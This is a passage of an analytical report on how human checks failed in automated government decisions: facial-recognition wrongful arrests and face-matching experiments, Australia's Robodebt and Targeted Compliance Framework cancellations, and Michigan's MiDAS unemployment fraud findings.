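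Osorio says the department's policy already treated a match as only a lead. Under a model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), facial recognition likewise does not by itself establish probable cause. In November 2026, ID Tech reports, Judge Chad Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

This improves on a departmental policy mainly because someone outside the department can enforce it. When an officer breaks a policy, the chief can discipline the officer or let it go, and can also rewrite the policy. The person arrested generally can't sue over the breach itself, but can sue over a violation of their constitutional rights, as Meredith let Osorio do. Meredith also saw "good reason" to think the warrant would not have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he settled on Osorio. This gives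 detectives a reason to tell magistrates about the search.

The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge takes the plaintiff's plausible allegations as true. The detective denies wrongdoing, and other courts are free to disagree with the ruling. The effect of the constitutional rule also depends on what counts as corroboration. Police in Gatlin's case had a witness, and the detective in Williams's case had compared the photographs himself. If either is enough, the rule will prevent very few of these arrests.

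### Why look-alikes pass the check

How useful it is to check a facial recognition match by comparing two photographs by eye depends on how the suspect was first identified.

Suppose one person in 10,000 (an invented figure) looks enough like the offender to fool a careful officer. If police suspect someone because of a tip and the faces then seem to match, the match is strong evidence, because an innocent suspect would fool the officer only one time in 10,000. But a database of 250,000 mug shots, about the size of the one in St. Louis, would contain around 25 innocent people who could fool the officer, and the software is designed to find them. If the offender has never been arrested, the top candidate will probably be one of the 25, and the officer will confirm the match. The officer's comparison adds almost no evidence in this case, because the search has already applied much the same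 test to everyone in the database.

When police build a lineup around a facial recognition match, the witness sees the same look-alike that the software picked, as in Woodruff's case. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness identification, told the Post that the software may pick someone so similar to the perpetrator that many people could not tell the two apart. "Of course they're going to pick him," he said. An Indiana statute, like Detroit's settlement, now requires other evidence against the suspect before police hold such a lineup.

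In their list of American cases for the ACLU, Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of 14 known wrongful arrests to lineups of this kind. In several others, an officer's own comparison was the only confirmation. People are much better at recognising familiar faces, but Alonzo Sawyer's own probation officer confirmed the false match before Maryland police arrested him in 2022. The Post reports that police had pressured the probation officer, who later retracted the identification.

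A face check also cannot catch an error unrelated to the face. Miami police arrested Jason Vernau in July 2024 over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. The software had correctly matched him to the man in the footage, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a legitimate $1,500 cheque. Even an expert face examiner would have approved the match, but anyone who checked the time of the transaction could have found the mistake.

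### Experiments on face matching

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested whether a prior verdict changes how people judge faces. They gave 376 paid volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces and asked how certain they were that each pair showed the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told it came from either a computer or a human. For each pair, half of the volunteers who saw labels saw "same person" and half saw "different people", so the labels contained no information about the correct answer.

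Volunteers wrongly accepted 25% of different-person pairs labeled "same", 17% of those labeled "different", and 19% of those with no label. The labels had almost exactly the same effect whether they were attributed to a computer or a person, although volunteers were more likely to say they distrusted other people's identifications. A second examiner who signs off on a facial recognition lead may therefore be biased as much by a colleague's verdict as by the software's.

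Howard and colleagues also found that the labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before saying "same", but had no clear effect on how well they could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. The volunteers apparently looked just as carefully as before but accepted a weaker resemblance. If so, telling reviewers to look carefully will not help much.

The label is only part of the problem, because even an unbiased opinion from an ordinary person is weak evidence when the faces are similar. Volunteers who saw no label accepted 70% of the true pairs and 19% of the false ones, so their agreement should multiply the odds of a true match by about 3.7. With a "same" label, the figures were 72% and 25%, and the multiplier was about 2.9. These pairs came from small test sets, and a search of a whole mug-shot database could turn up closer look-alikes.

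Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, used a task closer to a police examiner's. Their 149 online participants saw a picture of a criminal suspect and three candidates that a search had supposedly returned. All the candidates were presumably innocent, and participants could answer "none of them". In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. In another, they randomly assigned the candidates three descriptions, which said that one had committed similar crimes, one was in prison when this crime happened, and one had served in the Coast Guard.

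The scores changed how similar participants thought the faces looked, with average ratings of 4.2, 3.6 and 3.2 out of 7, but did not change whom they picked, since each candidate got about a third of the choices. The biographical details did affect whom participants picked. Of those who picked someone, 51% chose the man with similar past crimes, 23% chose the Coast Guard veteran, and 26% chose the man who could not have committed the crime because he was in prison at the time.

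That last figure may reflect inattention, because most participants did badly on a test of what they had read. The participants were also not professionals. The candidates in the first task were all white and those in the second were all Black, so race could partly explain why scores and biographies had different effects. If biographical details are the stronger influence, hiding the scores won't be enough, because an examiner who searches mug shots already knows that every candidate has been arrested. In the first task, 74% of participants picked an innocent man, as did 57% in the second, even though they could have picked nobody.

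*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments. In each, participants judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then, except in the control groups, another 84 with a simulated system's verdict in view. In the first experiment, the system was right 97.6% of the time, and participants knew this. Those who had its help improved from 75% correct to 83%, but they would have done far better by always agreeing with it.

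Participants also failed to catch the system's errors. On the different-person pairs that it wrongly called "same", their accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower than people managed unaided, though there were only two such pairs. In the last experiment, one version of the system made errors only on pairs that nearly everyone gets right, and participants still often accepted those errors. A system that was right only 55% of the time neither raised nor lowered their accuracy, even when they did not know how inaccurate it was.

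Trusting the software without a human check might be reasonable at a passport gate, where the question is whether two particular photographs match. In a police search the offender may not be in the database, so somebody has to be able to say "none of these". Carragher and Hancock cite an earlier study in which people looked for a target in lists of eight faces and had to say if the target was missing. Participants were right only 45% of the time, whether or not the target was on the list. Passport officers who used such software in their daily work were wrong on more than half of the lists.

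People and software can do better together if each judges separately and someone then combines the two answers, as both Howard's team and Carragher and Hancock point out. For police, Stewart and Kukucka recommend a similar approach, in which a second examiner works without knowing the first one's choice. They also recommend hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates, at least until the examiner has recorded a decision.

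### The police and prosecutors' case

Police credit facial recognition with solving crimes they would otherwise have struggled to solve. The best-known example is the investigation of the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, which led to more than 1,200 convictions. In laboratory tests with clear photographs, the software is almost perfect. The local prosecutor for Florence told the Post that officers have to be able to use common sense in identifying suspects, including those found with AI.

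Another good argument for facial recognition is that witnesses were misidentifying people long before the software existed. The National Registry of Exonerations lists 986 cases since 1989 in which a mistaken witness identification contributed to a wrongful conviction, more than a quarter of its total. A search that directs police to the right person early may spare several innocent people from being put in lineups.

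This is a reasonable defence of using the software to find leads. The Capitol investigation supports it well, because federal investigators also gathered phone location data and social media posts. It is a much weaker defence of arresting people on the basis of a match and a glance at two photographs, because the experiments give little reason to trust common sense to tell look-alikes apart. The laboratory results don't settle the matter either. A policing researcher at New York University told the Post that nobody has independently tested the software's accuracy as police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list.

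### Why the known cases cannot give an error rate

The Post knew of eight wrongful arrests in January 2025, and Yu and Wessler listed 14 in April 2026. These counts do not show that wrongful arrests are rare among the thousands of departments that use the technology, or that the problem is getting worse.

The count depends partly on definitions, but mostly on which cases come to light. The Post included Vernau, whom the software identified correctly, while Yu and Wessler left out both Vernau and Osorio. When the Post published, only seven states had laws that explicitly required disclosure of facial recognition, and police often write in reports only that someone "has been identified". Lipps had bank records and Gatlin had an unusually persistent lawyer, but an innocent person who pleads guilty to a minor theft to get out of jail will probably never be counted.

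The number of arrests that have followed a match is also unknown, because few departments keep records. If the 14 known cases are the only wrongful arrests, and police have made 10,000 arrests after a match, the error rate is 0.14%. If only one wrongful arrest in 20 becomes public, and police have made 2,000 arrests after a match, the rate is 14%. Both sets of numbers are invented, but the public record doesn't rule out either.

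Gould cites British software test results from December 2025 in which searches produced false positives for 5.3% of Asian men and no white men. These results are a good reason to worry about who bears the errors, but they do not cover what happens between a search result and an arrest.

Stewart and Kukucka suggest that police add faces of people known to be innocent to the candidate lists, such as similar-looking people who died before the crime. At present, an examiner who picks the wrong candidate may never find out. Including known innocents would reveal some wrong picks immediately, so a department could count them before anyone goes to jail.

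## Robodebt and cancelled job-seeker payments in Australia

In the facial recognition cases, a police officer or a witness usually looked at the match before the arrest. The Australian government did much less checking when it pursued hundreds of thousands of welfare debts between 2015 and 2019. Staff had previously investigated suspected overpayments by hand, but under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, a computer calculated the debt, and the person who supposedly owed it had to prove the calculation wrong.

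Robodebt mainly removed human review rather than doing it badly. Unlike the Dutch officials who handled flagged childcare benefit files, Australian staff never looked into most of the cases. But when the government defended the scheme, it relied on a kind of review, because recipients had a chance to correct the figures before it raised a debt.

### How averaging created debts

Recipients of Australian income support declare what they earn each fortnight, and their payment shrinks once this passes a threshold. The tax office has only the totals that employers report, often for a whole financial year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in Robodebt, describes how the scheme divided the reported total evenly between fortnights and compared each share with what the recipient had declared. If the share was higher, the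 government asked the recipient to explain the difference, and demanded repayment from anyone who could not.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other half. In this invented example, the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. She correctly declares no earnings while on the benefit and receives the full $600 in each of those 13 fortnights.

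A job-seeker's employer reports that she earned $26,000 that year, which averages $1,000 over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $1,000 in a fortnight would be entitled to only $150, so the system treats $450 of each of her 13 payments as an overpayment and raises a debt of $5,850, even though she owes nothing. Robodebt also added a 10% penalty, which brings the bill to $6,435.

Averaging sometimes gives the right answer. If the employer had given the exact dates of her job, the system would have spread the $26,000 over the 13 fortnights she worked and found no overpayment. But employers could report the whole financial year instead. A man who earned $1,000 every fortnight of the year, claimed benefit for half of it and hid his wages would also have an annual total of $26,000, and he would owe $5,850. He and the woman look the same in the tax data, so somebody has to find out when each of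 them worked.

### What staff did before Robodebt

Before Robodebt, compliance officers at the Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, reviewed possible overpayments themselves. The Royal Commission into Robodebt reported in July 2023, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview of the scheme. The department already compared its records with tax data, but it used a discrepancy only as a reason to open a file. Each year officers reviewed about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and strongest signs of overpayment. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to give more specific pay information. They used income averaging only in limited circumstances, and often with the recipient's agreement.

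Before Robodebt, officers reviewed the worst 20,000 files from each financial year. Robodebt began with a plan for 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, or about 14 times as many per year. The additional files were also weaker cases. The Royal Commission points out that officers had probably already recovered most of the money by reviewing the worst files, and that a discrepancy did not necessarily mean the person had been overpaid.

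Officers could not have investigated that many files without far more staff, and the government wanted to save money. It expected $1.7 billion over five years from the package that included Robodebt, mostly from Robodebt itself. That forecast depended on keeping staff out of most cases, so the government removed human review deliberately.

In the department's 2015 pilots, staff still handled the cases but could raise a debt from tax data if the recipient did not respond. Only about 40% of recipients made contact. The department nevertheless launched an online version in July 2016. The last stage of the trial had covered about 1,000 people, but that September the department expanded the online version to 20,000 letters a week, as many cases as officers had once reviewed in a year. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there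 was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during this online phase.

### How the check moved to the recipient

A Senate committee noted in the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* that checking annual income against fortnightly payments had "largely been outsourced" to the recipients. This was sensible in one respect, because recipients know better than any compliance officer when they worked, and a well-designed system might have asked them for the dates.

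Robodebt's letters instead sent people online to confirm their employer's name and their earnings. The woman in the example would probably confirm the $26,000, since it is correct. The commission found that some recipients did this without any warning that the system would then average the figure and raise a debt. They had checked a correct input but never saw the averaging, which was the faulty step. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

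People who suspected an error often struggled to prove it. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told recipients to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful. Many former recipients had moved, so they never received the letter and first heard of the debt from a debt collector. The debt notices did not explain how the debt was calculated.

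The department deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the letters and told officers to send people back to the website. Officers had trouble with the system too, and the department eventually had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries. The department could recalculate a debt once it had evidence of actual pay. But an officer who answered a complaint could correct only that person's debt, and the system went on averaging everyone else's income.

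The government's best defence was that it used averaging only as a last resort, when people had not taken the opportunity to provide better information. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, published in April 2017, largely accepted this. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, criticised technical problems but was satisfied that the debts were accurate on the information the department had. A later Ombudsman paper repeated this conclusion, but acknowledged that the department had changed how it gathered facts and the quality of information it was prepared to act on.

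That concession undermines the defence. The debts were "accurate" only in that the computer calculated correctly from information that could not show whether a debt existed. The defence also depends on silence meaning that a person had no better evidence. About 60% of people in the pilots never made contact, which gave the department good reason to know that silence often meant something else.

### Legal warnings and tribunal decisions

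In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which bases entitlement on actual fortnightly income. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 acknowledged that the plan would need new legislation. But the proposal that Cabinet approved the next month did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The magistrate who signed Porcha Woodruff's arrest warrant in Detroit also approved a document that omitted an essential fact.

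In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading Social Services officers during the preparation of that proposal and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. It did not refer either official to prosecutors, because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

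Some recipients got an effective review from the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could set aside a debt. Several tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove that someone had been overpaid. The department followed their directions in each case, usually by finding other evidence, but kept averaging in the others. Under its arrangements with Social Services, it should have referred these rulings for a possible appeal, and an appeal might have settled the question for everyone. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients had little chance of learning about them.

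The law firm Clayton Utz advised Social Services in August 2018 that averaging was unlawful, but the department left the advice in draft and did not act on it. The next year, when a recipient challenged a debt in the Federal Court, Human Services recalculated it to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. A second challenge ended in November 2019 with a court declaration that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. By then the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, had reached much the same conclusion. That month the government stopped using averaging to raise debts, and in 2020 it agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people. It wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion.

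This history also suggests that the institutional oversight Ben Green recommends can fail. Australia already had an ombudsman, an independent tribunal, in-house lawyers and a Cabinet process, and the Royal Commission found that the outside bodies had not hindered the scheme. The advance justification that Green calls for might well have exposed the income averaging, but it too depends on the agency being honest about what the system does.

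### Compensation and recommendations

The government settled a class action by Robodebt recipients in November 2020, and a court approved a second settlement in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost of Robodebt to the government at more than $2.4 billion. About 125,000 people are due to receive money from the second settlement, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Parliament passed a bill in September to exempt the payments from tax and income tests, so a payout should not reduce anyone's benefits. In August, Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the company that funded the lawsuit had appealed over its share.

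Two of the recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) deal directly with automated decisions. The first is for the government to consider a consistent legal framework for these decisions, and for agencies that automate them to give people a clear way to seek review, explain the process in plain language, and release their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. The second is for the government to consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit these systems. Neither would require a person to check each decision before it takes effect, so they are closer to Green's proposal than to an ordinary review requirement.

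Other recommendations address the ignored tribunal rulings. Agencies would bring significant rulings to senior officials' attention, and the new tribunal would publish those that affect the law or policy. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. This commits it to little on automated decisions, because it was asked only to "consider" creating a law and an auditor for them.

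### The Targeted Compliance Framework

When the Royal Commission reported, Australian agencies were already cancelling other people's payments unlawfully. This time an official was involved in every case.

Job seekers on income support must complete tasks such as searching for work and attending appointments. Since 2018 a largely automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, has tracked whether they do. Someone who repeatedly fails loses one week's payment at the first penalty and two weeks' at the second. The third penalty is cancellation, after which the person must wait four weeks and reapply. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, makes the penalty decisions.

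At the third penalty, a Services Australia official considered whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). If the official accepted the excuse, the payment continued. Otherwise the official recorded a failure in the computer system, which immediately cancelled the payment.

This procedure matched the law until April 2022. The law had said that the government "must" reduce or cancel the payment in these circumstances, but Parliament changed "must" to "may". Officials then also had to consider whether cancellation was an appropriate response to the person's situation. It might not be if, for example, the person missed a morning appointment without a good excuse but turned up that afternoon.

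Nobody changed the software or the instructions to staff. Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, 964 people lost their payments without anyone considering the new question. Another 45 people had payments cancelled automatically under a related rule after the department paused the first kind of cancellation.

Officials could still prevent a cancellation by accepting an excuse, so their review had some effect. But an official who rejected the excuse and still thought cancellation too harsh had no way to record this, because the system treated a failure and a cancellation as the same thing. Officials also did not try to exercise the discretion they now had, so a new button on the screen would not have been enough without instructions that told them what to decide.

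It is not known how many people would have kept their payments if officials had made proper decisions. The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful because nobody had exercised the discretion, but officials who did exercise it might still have cancelled many of the payments.

### Why nobody noticed for 17 months

DEWR had intended the new wording to support its existing practice, and the official explanation of the bill reflected this. When Services Australia saw a draft in April 2021, it asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR wrote that it expected no changes to policy or process, and there is no record that Services Australia raised the matter again. Within DEWR, the policy team assumed the lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording meant.

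The confusion was partly excusable. Australian law lets the department use computer programs to make social security decisions and treats the results as the secretary's own. The Ombudsman acknowledges that the courts have not clearly settled whether a person must exercise every discretion. But the Ombudsman's guidance is that agencies should not automate discretions until they have independent legal advice, and DEWR told the Ombudsman that it had given no legal consideration to how the change would affect automated cancellations.

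Routine quality checks could not find the error either. They mostly tested whether officials had followed the rules as the agencies understood them, and both agencies misunderstood the rule in the same way. The successive sign-offs in Detroit had a similar shared blind spot. Outside lawyers noticed the error in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter.

DEWR then took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice. It received a draft in March 2024 but did not pause the cancellations until July. The Ombudsman accepted that the position in September 2023 may have been too uncertain to require an immediate pause, but said the department knew enough to act without delay once it had the draft.

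DEWR accepted all the Ombudsman's recommendations in August 2025. It had already paused several other penalties in March because of legal and operational failures that, according to the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), affected more than 10,000 people. In June, a review by the consultancy Deloitte concluded that the computer system was unstable, that its logic did not match the law, and that nobody could vouch for the decisions it produced.

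### Penalties resume in October 2026

On 26 October 2026 DEWR restarted two of the paused penalties. Job seekers can again have their payments suspended if they refuse suitable work, and cancelled if they do not reconnect with employment services within four weeks of a suspension.

DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, had said in August that penalties would resume only when IT systems and decision-making complied with the law. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, he also repeated a government promise to involve humans in key parts of the process, "where required by law". The update also lists the penalties that remain paused, including the cancellations in the Ombudsman's first report, which DEWR expects to resume in early 2027.

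The role of staff in the resumed cancellations is disputed. In *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) says the system can cancel a payment without human oversight. In the August statement, Duggan mentioned better guidance for decision-makers, which suggests that staff have some role, but did not explain what they check.

The question matters more here than it did for the original 964 people. Welfare groups say the rules that have now resumed led to more than 80,000 cancellations in one year before the pause (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*). Spending ten minutes on each would take officials about 13,300 hours a year, or roughly eight full-time staff. Review on this scale is affordable, but ten minutes may not be long enough to find out why someone stopped responding.

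The government is also compensating people for earlier cancellations. It has invited more than 50,000 people to apply, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026). The invitations cover many more kinds of cancellation than the 964 cases, and an invitation does not prove that a particular decision was unlawful. DEWR is using its own records to find people who may be eligible, which should help those who never knew anything was wrong. But they still have to apply, and Robodebt showed that many people may not answer a government letter.

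The government has been slower to introduce new safeguards than to restart penalties. The 2022 law that introduced the word "may" also required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on fairness, transparency and privacy in digital employment services. After the Royal Commission reported, the department delayed the framework to keep it consistent with the government's planned approach to all automated decisions. The Ombudsman objected that DEWR could have issued the rules and revised them later. In late October 2026, more than four years after Parliament required the framework, it was still a draft.

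The wider reform also appears unfinished. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a general law, but it is unclear whether Parliament has passed one. The Human Technology Institute (2025) told the department that reform was needed to make automated systems lawful and accountable. Terry Carney, a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging influenced a 2018 tribunal ruling, concludes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms made and proposed since Robodebt protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes of such failures.

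The government has also automated decisions elsewhere. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) describes a program that calculates support packages for older Australians. A human assessor meets the applicant and enters the information but cannot override the result.

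## Automated unemployment fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency used averaged wages to accuse people of fraud, much as Robodebt used averaged income to claim that people owed debts. The agency later re-examined more than 60,000 of these fraud findings and published separate results for those a computer had made alone and those staff had worked on, a comparison that isn't available for Robodebt.

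State law already presupposed human review, requiring the agency to appoint representatives who "shall promptly examine claims and make a determination of the facts". In 2021, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* that a computer program is clearly not such a representative. But the state had asked bidders for software that could decide every type of issue without staff. The resulting system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), went live in October 2013, and the agency turned off its automated fraud decisions in August 2015.

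### How MiDAS found fraud

An investigation began when a former employer objected to a claim, or when the software found that someone had received both wages and benefits in the same quarter. The agency asked employers for each week's pay. If the agency got only a quarterly total, MiDAS averaged that total over the 13 weeks, which could show people earning wages in weeks when they had no job.

An employer's exact weekly figures could also lead to a false accusation. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each paycheck for each week. The employer reported what she had earned each week, the numbers did not match, and MiDAS found fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name.

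Under Michigan law, fraud requires an intentional misrepresentation or omission, but MiDAS could not judge intent. It relied on a questionnaire with two questions. The first asked whether the person had intentionally given false information. According to a dissenting judge in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, 2023), the software ignored a "no". The second asked why the person believed they were entitled to benefits and offered eight answers. Choosing "I needed the money", or either of two answers about someone else filing for them, led to a fraud finding. Four answers led to a demand for repayment without a fraud finding, and only "Other" took the case out of the automated process. There was no option for people who believed they were entitled because they met the rules.

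People had 10 days to answer the questionnaire if they had chosen electronic letters, and 14 if they used the post. If they did not answer, MiDAS recorded intentional fraud. The US Department of Labor found that most of the automated fraud findings it reviewed resulted from unanswered questionnaires. The questionnaire did not mention fraud or warn that silence would count as guilt, and the emails told people only to check their online accounts. MiDAS also searched six years of old claims, so many recipients had stopped claiming long before and had little reason to log in. The agency kept writing to the same addresses even when letters came back as undeliverable.

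The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of twice the amount if it was under $500 and four times the amount otherwise. It also charged interest of 1% a month. Most states charged a penalty of 10 to 15%, according to an agency official's testimony. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal lawsuit, received a bill for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

A finding became final unless the person protested within 30 days. The agency could then take the person's tax refunds and part of their wages, which was how some people first learned of the accusation. Those who did get the letters could call a number for more information, but the state auditor found that staff left over 90% of calls unanswered. Reviewing findings after a complaint was therefore a poor substitute for checking them before the decision.

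### What "staff involvement" meant

*Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, gives the fullest account of what staff did. Each case passed through a series of stages, and the file showed an employee's name beside a stage, or the word "batch" if MiDAS had changed the stage automatically. Employees could open a case, enter a mailed answer, or click to record that none had come. They could also make the fraud finding themselves, but they used the same fixed if-then rules as the software, called "logic trees." The rules required them to find fraud whenever a questionnaire went unanswered.

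Michelle Davison's file names the employees involved in every relevant stage of her case except one. In October 2014 the agency sent a questionnaire to an address in Flint that she had probably left. A notice it sent there two weeks later was returned as undeliverable. In December she gave the agency a new address, a homeless shelter, but the agency did not resend the questionnaire, and in January it found that she had committed fraud. An examiner later swore that he had decided the case on the information available and that his manager had approved the decision. Davison won an appeal in 2017.

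The returned letter was a good reason to doubt that Davison had ever seen the questionnaire. But the rule depended only on whether an answer had arrived, so an examiner applying it would have reached the same result however carefully they reviewed the case. If neither the examiner nor the manager could depart from the rule, their review was nominal, even though both signed.

Kristen Mendyk's case had even less human input. An employee opened it, but *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, notes that "batch" completed the last stages within seconds, sometime between 8pm and 1am. The agency's witness nevertheless concluded that an examiner had made the decision. In Hyon Pak's case, though, the court eventually accepted that people had been genuinely involved. Pak had answered an earlier, clearer questionnaire,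 and an examiner swore that she had taken his history into account. The agency later reversed those findings too.

CSG, a consulting company, had advised the agency to have MiDAS only recommend decisions and to have an examiner review each one. But examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software, and not to agree with it. CSG also wanted to change an agency culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the consequences too punitive. Because the penalties were 400%, that reluctance may have been one of the old system's better safeguards.

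### The re-examination

When the first results came out in December 2016, the state had reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* reports that 20,965 of those reviewed turned out not to be fraudulent, which is the source of the well-known 93% error rate. In May 2017 the Associated Press (2017) compared that rate with a reversal rate of about 44% for cases with some staff involvement, about half of which the agency had reviewed by then. The agency's announcement that day, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017), puts the reversal rate at 47.5%.

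*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) allows a better comparison because its final results cover both groups in full.

| Results published | How the agency had made the finding | Cases re-examined | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017, interim | Computer with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
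| August 2017, final | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, final | Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Among fraud findings that nobody had appealed, Michigan's unemployment agency reversed about 34,200 automated ones (85%) and about 9,900 made partly by humans (44%), or 70% of the total. Another 4,955 cases had already gone through appeals.

The boundary between the two groups is unclear. In May the agency said that roughly 28,000 cases had some staff involvement, but in August it counted only 22,589 as referred to an investigator, even though the total number of cases reviewed had grown. It may have reclassified some cases as computer-only when an employee had merely opened a file or clicked a button. It also estimated that only about 14.8% of the findings might have resulted from "auto-adjudication" as the plaintiffs in an earlier lawsuit used the term,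 whereas the computer-only group makes up 64% of the final review.

### Why the two rates are hard to compare

The difference between the 85% error rate without staff and the 44% rate with staff can't be attributed to staff involvement alone, because cases were not randomly assigned to the two groups. A person who chose "Other" and wrote an explanation left the automated process, while a person who never saw the questionnaire usually stayed in it. Staff therefore probably handled more of the cases with some evidence to consider.

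According to the 2020 class-action ruling, the re-examiners overturned every finding that was based on a failure to respond. They may not have done so consistently, since Davison, who had not responded, seems to have won only on a later appeal. This practice alone could account for the gap in reversal rates. Suppose that 79% of the automated findings and 20% of the partly human ones were based on a failure to respond, and that the re-examiners reversed 30% of the remaining findings in each group. The overall reversal rates would then be 85% and 44%, even though staff had judged the cases with responses no better than the computer had. These shares are invented, and the agency did not publish the real ones.

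People whose fraud findings were reversed may still have owed money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The agency had an interest in saying this, but it is plausible, since honest people often misreport their pay. The difference between error and fraud still mattered a great deal to someone facing a penalty of four times the benefits.

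In the May 2017 batch, 72% of the reversals, or about 4,950 cases, were of partly human findings based on wages averaged over a quarter. The Department of Labor had since disallowed averaging, and the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Excluding these cases leaves about 1,900 reversals and a reversal rate of about 20% instead of 47.5%. An examiner who has only a quarterly total cannot tell when a person worked, so more examiners, or more conscientious ones, would have caught few of these errors, while a rule against averaging would have prevented most of them.

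Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. An investigator could have tried to contact the claimant before making an accusation. In a further 7.5%, the agency had received useful information after the decision but nobody had acted on it.

Staff may well have prevented some wrongful accusations by dropping cases, which the re-examination would have missed because it covered only cases that ended in a fraud finding. But even if staff involvement explains the whole gap between the two rates, more than two in five of the findings they worked on were not upheld on re-examination.

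### The 2017 settlement

The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, had MiDAS's automated fraud decisions switched off in August 2015, before any court ordered it. She did so after employees warned that the system was finding fraud too often, a pattern they had noticed across many files, though they could do little about any single one. The Department of Labor had also begun to review the agency's practices, and in November it formally reported that they violated federal law. Moffett-Massey disputed that any rule forbade automated fraud decisions.

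A federal lawsuit, Zynda v. Arwood, had begun that April and was settled in February 2017. The agency agreed to re-examine its fraud findings and suspend collection of the debts produced by the automated system. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) lists other commitments, most of which it describes as existing practice. The agency would make all reasonable attempts to contact people, send findings by post as well as email, and wait for any appeal to finish before collecting money. It would also get wage records that showed which week the person had earned the money.

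Trained staff were reviewing all potential fraud cases before the legislature banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The requirement for weekly wage records probably did more good than either the reviews or the ban, because it let staff see when an accusation was wrong. But in 2021 a claimants' lawyer told Bridge Michigan that he heard every day from people with problems like the earlier ones, though calls to one lawyer can't show how common those problems were.

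### Bauserman and Cahoo

When the agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman in December 2014, he protested on time, as a wrongly accused person was supposed to do. The hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015, before it had looked at his evidence. That September, the agency declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money.

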